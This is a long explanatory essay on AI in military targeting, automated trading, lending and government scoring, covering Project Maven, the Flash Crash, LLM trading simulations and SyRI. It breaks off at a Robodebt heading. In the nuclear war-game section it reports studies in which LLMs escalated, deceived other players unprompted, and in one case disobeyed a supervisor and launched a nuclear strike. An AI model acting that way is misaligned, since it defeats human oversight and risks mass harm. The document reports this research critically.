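Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published Shabibi's study with The Intercept in November 2026. The study compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

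| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153, a difference that could be due to chance. Maven could still have contributed to the additional deaths, since one of its purposes is to find more targets.

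In 2017, before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military go after targets faster. A man who had worked in Afghanistan told The Continent that strikes in that country normally had to pass five checks, including that no civilians were present, and that the military relaxed these checks in Africa.

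The timing fits the new rules better than it fits Maven, at least at first. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) gives Amnesty International's counts of 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, 47 in 2018, and 24 in the first two months of 2019. If the first count covers April to December, the rate was about 3.8 strikes a month before Maven, 3.9 in its first full year, and 12 in early 2019. Amnesty's counts differ from Airwars', but they suggest that the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived.

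That roughly fits Manson's account of the software's first months. The special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Later they found it sometimes helped, though its detections were still wrong more than half the time. The pace of strikes tripled in early 2019, when Maven was in wider use, but the counts can't show why.

The looser rules also applied for about eight months of the "before" period. A cleaner comparison would begin in April 2017, so that both periods fell under the same rules. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that didn't would be even better, but nobody outside the government can do this because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified.

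The death counts are uncertain too. Africa Command said in 2019 that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian, while Amnesty had documented at least 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars tally, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports that Airwars rates as fair or that US forces have confirmed. The study's minimum is 104 for only four years, probably because it includes a wider set of reports, some of them weaker.

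Shabibi's cautious conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is therefore better supported than any claim that Maven caused the increase. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company could support that claim with error rates or strike records if the Pentagon let it publish them.

### Speed, information and mistakes

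One argument for these systems is that they can detect things people miss. During an early raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on a record day. That is a substantial benefit for an army defending itself against a larger one.

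There is much less evidence that the systems make fewer mistakes than people. The US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 did not involve Maven. Google, an early partner, had left the project after staff protests, and one member of the Maven team later argued that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed putting AI on drone cameras. Another, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Both had helped to build the software and were guessing what it would have done. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson that people always say it will save lives without specifying how.

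CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not errors. Manson reports that the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The models have since improved a great deal, but ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which accepts there is a serious case for military AI, warns that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave in conditions unlike their training data. The Pentagon could test how Maven affects mistakes by giving analysts old footage with known outcomes, having half of them use Maven, and counting the civilians each group missed.

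Even a much lower error rate might not reduce the number of people killed by mistake if AI lets an army carry out more strikes. An army that carries out three times as many strikes has to cut wrongful deaths per strike by two-thirds just to keep the total constant. More strikes could also shorten a war or replace cruder attacks, so the total is not the only moral consideration. But supporters who say the technology saves civilians need to specify whether they are comparing it with the same strikes without AI or with the smaller number that people would have managed.

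### The pressure to shorten review

Two armies can each have good reason to review targets less, even if both would rather review them more. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops, fires and drives away within eight minutes. An army that takes ten minutes to check the target will miss it and may lose soldiers to the next missile, so it cuts the check to five. The enemy then learns to move within four. After a few rounds, both armies check less carefully and neither has gained an advantage. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

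US leaders talk in much the same way. Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the benefits of AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control.

This argument is strong for a launcher but weak for a building. The school in Minab could not move, and taking another day to check the site would probably have made little military difference unless commanders needed to hit the base next to it by surprise. An army could keep short reviews for targets that move or shoot and require longer ones for everything else. That would take discipline, because the same staff use the same software for both kinds of target, and habits they form when reviewing launchers can carry over to buildings.

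As human review gets shorter, software that recommends targets becomes harder to distinguish from a weapon that picks its own targets. Donahue later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and added that ultimately "all this stuff will become automated".

### Lindsay's case for human judgement

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, thinks people who expect machines to replace soldiers have misunderstood the economics. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, argues that AI has succeeded in business because companies have plentiful data, many chances to learn from repetition, and stable institutions. War offers much less of all three because it is rare, confusing and lawless, so AI's success in commerce may be a poor guide to how well it will do in combat.

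Lindsay's second point is that when something becomes cheaper or easier to produce, the things used with it become more valuable. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter and jam. AI makes it easier to make predictions, such as that a shape in a video is a truck, but somebody still has to judge whether the truck matters, whether the data are misleading, and what a strike would achieve. In the title of an earlier paper, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued that AI "increases the importance of humans in war".

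Part of this now looks dated. Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but armies now use AI in targeting on a large scale. Other parts have held up well. Stanley told Congress that the world's best computer-vision models "mean nothing" without a workflow built around how people make decisions. The early models did worst in unfamiliar terrain, as one would expect from Lindsay's argument about data. If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school, more accurate object detection would not have prevented it.

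Lindsay shows why judgement is worth more, but not that armies will use more of it. If a factory buys faster machines but keeps only one inspector, the inspector's work becomes more valuable and also much harder. Commanders who want more targets face the same temptation to add speed without adding people to check the results, and the officer repeating "Accept" seems to have worked under such an arrangement.

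Lindsay also expects automation to cause suffering that outsiders fail to appreciate, especially in long, limited conflicts. The war in Somalia is one such conflict. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration there, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", though that may have been true only for the US military.

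### Nuclear command and war games

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and provoke retaliation before anyone discovered the mistake. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative already aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically, because people would be too slow. Lindsay quotes a 1983 warning by Daniel Deudney about "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD, for missile defence and nuclear response.

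The US military is connecting its nuclear and conventional systems more closely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications. AI is central to the part of the plan that turns incoming data into information commanders can use, and Maven has become a core component of the wider effort. Software could therefore select and summarise the warnings a leader sees in a crisis, when the leader has only minutes to question them. The plan doesn't give AI the power to launch weapons.

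In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of rival nations in simulated crises. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five showed a statistically significant initial escalation, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalating ones, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

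A 2025 study by a different team, also led by a researcher named Xu, found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Stronger reasoning didn't remove the problem. In some simulations, a model disobeyed its supervisor's commands and launched a nuclear strike.

AI companies have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, so the results don't reliably show how often current systems would escalate. A model may also behave differently in a role-play than it would with real sensor data and a real commander. Human leaders escalate too, so to find out whether an LLM is more dangerous than a general, researchers would have to put both through the same crises. They would need to repeat each crisis many times, because a nuclear launch in one game out of a hundred would matter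 enormously but would be easy to miss in ten games.

Military users are more likely to ask an LLM for options than to let it command, and Batir describes its work in Maven this way. A model's tendency to escalate could still affect the decision. If it proposes four responses to an attack and three are military, a president who picks the mildest has still chosen from a list that leans towards force. Fully disconnecting the model from the launch system would stop it from firing a weapon against orders, but wouldn't change the options it proposes.

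## Finance: automated trading and lending

Automated trading software can respond to a price change before a person notices it, so orders don't get the individual review that an officer can give to the targets of air strikes. People control the software by setting limits beforehand and stopping it afterwards if they need to. Lending is slower, so a bank could have someone check every application. But if all the banks use the same model, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses may have nowhere else to go.

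### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Selling them all at once would drive the price down, so a trader enters the total into an execution program and chooses how fast to sell. The program splits it into thousands of small orders. For each order, it reads the latest prices, picks a size, a price and an exchange, and sends the order through a broker's system, which checks it against preset limits.

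At the exchange, another program matches buyers with sellers. Most large exchanges run some form of double auction. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this mechanism for an experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. The exchange tracks the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell, and a trade happens as soon as a new order closes the gap between them, without waiting for a person. If the lowest offer is $2.00 and a buyer bids $2.05, the buyer pays $2.00.

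The fastest firms do all this in well under a thousandth of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and in that time a program that sends one order per millisecond sends 250. Any resulting trades are hard to undo because each is a contract with another party, and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow circumstances, such as when the price is obviously absurd.

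AI agents take actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. They can be much slower when they run on LLMs. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured more than four minutes for one decision by TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM roles discuss a trade before making it. A person could read the reasoning in that time, but a firm with hundreds of agents would need many reviewers, who would soon be rushing their approvals. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that having a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

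### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of automated trading took about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September (times are New York time):

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its staff have set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no condition on price or time.
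- **2:41 p.m.** High-frequency trading firms, which have been buying the contracts, start to sell them too. They pass contracts back and forth so quickly that volume rises, and the program responds by selling faster.
- **2:45:13 p.m.** In the next 14 seconds, these firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their holdings. Few other buyers remain. The price has fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.
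- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes, buyers come back, and the price soon begins to recover.
- **3:00 p.m.** Most share prices are back to sensible levels. Since 2:40, however, people and programs have made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had been, some of them at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancel these trades.

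At its worst, the crash had erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. A rule the exchange had written in advance stopped the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading. No person could have decided on a pause and carried it out in those few seconds.

The fund's program did what its settings required. The fault was in the sensing stage of the control loop, because its settings used high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Volume can also be high when the same few firms are selling the same contracts to each other. In 2015, US authorities also blamed misleading orders placed that day by a London trader, Navinder Sarao, so the fund's program may have been only one of several causes.

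### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its customers' orders, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it, and a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

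At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff an error message that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. At 9:30, customers' orders reached the eighth server, which kept trading on each one as if it had not yet bought or sold any shares. Staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run the old function too.

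Knight's staff stopped the system at about 10:15. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had the authority to switch the router off at 9:31, but they lacked the information to know that they should. Wiener objected to relying on an off switch for this reason. The SEC's order against Knight also describes a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated. The limit could have stopped the trading automatically, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

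### Why more models may not cancel a mistake

The fund's program and Knight's router followed simple rules that their owners could have read, and neither was an AI model. LLMs can respond to news and to situations nobody has written a rule for, but many firms may end up using the same few models. That would make correlated error more likely, where many systems make mistakes at the same time because they share models, data or inputs.

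Markets usually cope with individual mistakes because the mistakes partly cancel out. If one trader buys too much and another sells too much, the price hardly moves. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much cancels. Suppose *N* models each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *N* variances, each σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

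[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged, so the variance can't fall below ρσ² however many models take part.

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the price gap, since that part pushes the price towards the true value, and compared what was left. The variance of a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48.

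| Number of models | Variance of the average, as measured | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 7 | 0.0116 | 0.0030 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

With 100 models, the variance of their average error is about 48 times what it would be if the models were independent. Even an unlimited number of them would average out their errors only about as well as two independent models. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study that found still more overlap, with ten LLM forecasters worth about 1.4 independent ones.

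But some of what Ross and colleagues measured may not be error. They removed only the response to the price gap, so if all seven models sensibly bought less when analysts were gloomy, that shared response would also count towards the floor. The row for 100 models also assumes that the other 93 would resemble the seven tested.

More capable models behaved more alike. Capability, measured by general benchmarks rather than trading skill, explained about half of the variation in correlation between pairs of models. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this result holds up, a regulator who persuades banks to buy from different AI companies may gain less diversity than expected. The evidence is thin, though, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, and so few pairs would reveal only a large supplier effect.

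### When the shared information is right, and when it is wrong

Correlated trading isn't always harmful, because if everyone makes the same correct judgement, the price reaches its proper level sooner. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced a growing share of them with copies of one LLM. For all three models tested, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily as the share of LLMs rose. When only LLMs traded, the gap averaged about $1.33 to $2.10. The model that traded most aggressively on the price gap did best.

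Every trader then received the same misleading commentary in every round, which put the asset's value 25–30% below the available estimate. This time, pricing got worse as the share of LLMs rose. In a market of LLMs alone, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, between 42% and 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the commentary was harmless.

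Random traders are a slightly odd comparison, because they read nothing and so can't be misled. People who read the same commentary might have made the same mistake. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower value, so part of the effect may come from LLMs following that instruction. A firm could perhaps train a model not to follow instructions in what it reads, but a convincing and widely shared mistake about the economy would still be a problem.

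### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena studied what happens when agents with similar habits hold the same share. They first showed three recent LLMs, here called Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, a series of market snapshots and recorded how often each would buy, sell or hold 300 shares. All three usually sold all their shares after one unconfirmed piece of bad news. Without news, they differed. Luna never traded on price changes. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

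They then ran one-hour market simulations with up to 800 agents that followed these recorded habits. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price dropped below the true value of $100.

In one test, a large seller outside the group of agents drove the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in the 2010 crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents trading, the fall deepened to 17.3%, and the agents sold about two-thirds of their investors' shares at least 5% below their true value. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with 400 Luna agents. The most quoted figure comes from DeepSeek, the worst of the three models. All three do roughly the same job, and an investor choosing between them would have no obvious way to tell which one's selling would deepen a crash.

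In another test, a false headline moved the price by only 0.1% when no agents were present. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6%, whichever model they followed. The agents together held 120,000 shares, but when a single seller sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents caused a larger drop because their orders all arrived within four minutes, faster than other traders could buy.

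US exchanges now pause trading in a large company's shares if the price spends 15 seconds at a limit set 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 runs with the false headline, this pause never started, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

Wang and Saxena also tried hard limits, which are fixed rules outside the AI model that stop or cap its actions without asking the model. An order freeze stopped the agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Position and loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest fall was:

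| | After the false headline | In the crash from outside |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Position and loss limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and both limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The limits removed everything the agents had added to the crash caused from outside, and nearly everything they had added after the headline. Because the limits depend only on prices and holdings, they worked without better or more varied models. In all 15 market variations that Wang and Saxena tried, the result with the freeze and limits stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the result without agents.

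The design of the limit matters. When Wang and Saxena replaced the rule that stops an agent from trading with one that sells its shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. A rule that looks prudent for one investor can be a correlated error if every investor follows it. The order freeze has a drawback too. Even in an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

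The figure of 400 agents comes from simulations of a thinly traded share. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for the headline to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to hold the same share and use the same model. Real agents also don't all trade on the same schedule. When each simulated agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the rate was back to 97%, so spreading the orders out raises the number of agents needed but doesn't prevent crashes.

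Agents that decided every minute instead of every four minutes deepened the externally caused crash to 35.9%. To protect investors from a slow model, an owner would do better to add a fast-acting limit than to buy a faster model.

Wang and Saxena checked the code of seven published LLM trading designs and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. US and EU rules already require conventional trading firms to have comparable limits. The seven designs are research prototypes, and a firm could add the limits before trading with real money, but some firms may not have done so. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the software company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. A bank that lacks only the reporting procedure is in much less danger than one that lacks the kill switch.

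### LLMs that follow the crowd less than people do

In experiments at the Federal Reserve, however, LLMs copied other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with LLMs in place of people. Each trader received a private but imperfect clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and then decided whether to buy or sell. People in such studies sometimes ignore their own clue and copy the others. The LLMs relied mostly on their own information, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But when the instructions explicitly told the LLMs to maximise profit, they could be made to herd in situations where following the crowd was profitable.

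This is compatible with the simulated crashes. The Federal Reserve uses "herding" to mean copying other traders against one's own information. Wang and Saxena's agents didn't need to observe each other after the headline. They sold together because they had the same information and the same tendencies. Instances of the same model can therefore act in unison without copying each other. The herding experiment gives each trader a different clue, which removes much of what they would otherwise have in common.

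Later work also makes the comparison with people less favourable to LLMs. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which LLMs formed fewer price bubbles than people, then tests 15 models in a market with six traders and 50 rounds. In each round, the price was the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast that is far too high still turns out to be nearly correct.

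Some of the advanced models settled on a price of 60. Others produced bubbles much like those of human participants. Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three rounds. When they mixed different models in one market, the same set-up could stay calm in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. Advanced models that were steady when trading with models of the same kind began to follow the trend when other traders did, because it earned them more. Diversity, the remedy implied by the formula for correlated error, therefore didn't guarantee stability in these markets.

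Struski and colleagues found that LLMs could be poor traders even without a bubble. In the fifth round of their double auction, prices in the best LLM market still varied about three times as much as they had among people in the original 1962 experiment. That market used the smallest model. The larger GPT model tended to hold out for tiny improvements in price, and many worthwhile trades never happened.

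Even where a stronger model trades better, its advantage may depend on few others having it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play a game in which those who choose the less popular of two sides win. One copy of a stronger model had a small, uncertain advantage over ten copies of a weaker one. Six copies did worse than the five weaker agents because the six tended to choose the same side. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but it suggests investors could have a selfish reason to want different models. Until the best model is widely used, though, each investor still has a reason to pick it, and they may all end up with the same model, which none of them wanted.

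### Five lenders with one model

A loan application leaves time for a person to intervene, and if one bank refuses, the applicant can try another. A second application helps only if the second bank might decide differently.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of people who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, they all refuse the same people, so the chance is 20%. Among 100,000 creditworthy people who apply to all five, about 32 get no loan in the first case and about 20,000 in the second.

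Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so an auditor who checked only one lender would find a 20% error rate either way. To discover the difference, a regulator would have to compare different lenders' decisions about the same applicants.

A more accurate shared model would still leave many creditworthy people unable to borrow. If it wrongly refused 5% of them instead of 20%, every lender would make far fewer mistakes, but 5,000 of the 100,000 would still get no loan anywhere. To shut out as few people as the five independent lenders do, the shared model could wrongly refuse only one person in 3,125. Using two independent models, each with the original 20% error rate, would cut the share of people refused everywhere from 20% to 4%.

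Real lenders are somewhere between these extremes. They often rely on the same credit records, so one wrong entry can mislead all of them even if their models differ. But two lenders with the same model may choose different cut-offs, and a loan officer may overrule the score. An officer who accepts most of the software's recommendations restores little independence. If the lenders rent the model from one supplier, a single update could change who gets credit at all five.

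The research on shared algorithms mostly concerns decisions in general, not loans. Ross and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 LLMs, which found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers. Neither result can show how often several real lenders wrongly refuse the same people because of a shared model.

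The opposite mistake is more dangerous for the banks. If a shared model underestimates how often some group of borrowers will default, all five lenders make the same bad loans and lose money in the same year. Competitors can usually take over the customers of a single bank with bad loans, but if all five have them, they may cut lending at the same time, including to people who have always paid.

### How far financial firms use advanced AI

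The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose a risk to the financial system as a whole. The committee, which is responsible for the UK's financial stability, also found little evidence that firms were using such AI in core decisions about credit, insurance or trading. One reason was that firms thought the models were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk.

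The Bank's assessment covers what the committee calls more advanced AI, such as complex deep learning, LLMs and agents. Many lenders have used simpler statistical scores for decades, and two lenders can share one of those as easily as an LLM. So the assessment is good evidence that LLMs aren't deciding most British loans, but it doesn't show how similar lenders' decisions already are.

The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. The newer figures in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) suggest that firms are moving in that direction, but cautiously. They come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026:

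| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% |
| To act within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The survey also counts firms, not money, so a firm using an agent to sort invoices counts as much as one using an agent to trade bonds. In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

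Agents could also reach the financial system through its customers. An ordinary investor with an agent-run account isn't a regulated bank and wouldn't appear in a survey of financial firms. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent does what its owner wants. Suppose thousands of savers have agents that watch for bad news about their bank. It makes sense for each saver to move their money at the first sign of trouble, but if the agents all do it within minutes, even a sound bank could run short of cash before its managers or the Bank of England could respond.

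Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, added that trading agents could collude and make it harder to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank is now studying this behaviour with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's simulation work could also explore whether giving agents different objectives would make them less likely to worsen a crisis (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

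## Surveillance, policing and welfare: decisions made by score

Someone who loses a welfare payment can't apply to a different government, the way a borrower refused by one bank can try another. Governments hold tax, housing and police records, and officials increasingly use software to search these for people worth investigating. A person with a wrong score can get it corrected only if they find out about it and reach an official who can change it.

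### From a record to a consequence

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, benefits, housing and fines.
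2. A data agency combined the records and replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software gave each case points for risk indicators, with more points for rarer ones. One example of an indicator was a very steep rise in someone's bank balance within a year.
4. If the points reached a preset cut-off, the agency restored the name and sent the file to the labour inspectorate.
5. Analysts there decided whether the case deserved an investigation. If so, the minister sent a "risk report" to the bodies taking part, which could use it for two years.
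6. If an investigation then cost someone a benefit, they could presumably appeal against that decision. The law didn't require anyone to tell them about the risk report, though they could ask whether there was one.

Mistakes in the early steps are hard for officials to notice later. If the agency links a claimant to a stranger's bank account, the score will be wrong even though the software worked as designed, and the analyst will see the same wrong file. The claimant could spot the mistake at once but has no reason to know the file exists. By the time they can appeal, they may already have lost the money they need to live on.

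The government also kept secret the risk model, indicators and data used in each project. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report without that information.

### How a prediction can confirm itself

The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The campaigners who sued argued that more investigations there would find more irregularities, which would confirm the districts' bad reputation.

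Police forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more. A program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and only patrols record new ones. After 100 new incidents, the totals are 160 and 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After 900, it would be 96%. A police chief who checked the forecast against the new records would find it right every time, because patrols record incidents only where the program sends them.

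Dividing police visits among districts in proportion to past records is a gentler rule, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the records as coloured balls in an urn. Each day, the police draw a ball to choose which district to visit. If they find a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour.

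If two districts have equal crime, the first district's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution set by the starting records. If those records show 60 incidents in the first district and 40 in the second, the first district's share stays at 60% on average, however many years of data the police collect. If they show only three and two, chance matters much more, and the first district has about a 5% chance of eventually getting over 90% of the patrols.

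Even a slight difference in crime between the two districts makes the result worse. If police find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets practically all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated this with data from Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen district had seven. But drug use in the first, as estimated from health surveys, was only about 1.6 times that in the second. Dividing patrols between the two in proportion to drug use would have given the first district 61% of them, but the model sent it 100%.

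Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police from places that nobody patrols. In a comparison of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the correct share for the first was 56.7%. The paper's formula gives about 60% if residents' reports count as much as incidents that patrols discover. A city could probably tolerate that error, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which they don't.

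The correction is to give less weight to incidents from places that police visit more. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but patrols spend 90% of their time in one and 10% in the other. Out of 100 discovered incidents, about 90 will come from the first district and 10 from the second. If the police randomly remove 90% of the first group and 10% of the second from the data, about nine remain from each. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied the method to PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, by filtering its input data, so a police force could use it without access to the supplier's code.

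The correction can work only if the police force keeps some patrols in both districts, because a district with no patrols would produce no new data. It may also fail if officers are more likely to record the same behaviour in one district than in the other, since it adjusts only for how often they visit.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts help to prevent crime. In a randomised trial that Mohler and colleagues published in 2015, Los Angeles patrols using an algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, which sold the method. The trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, so the feedback problem was probably smaller than it would be for drug crime.

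### Robodebt

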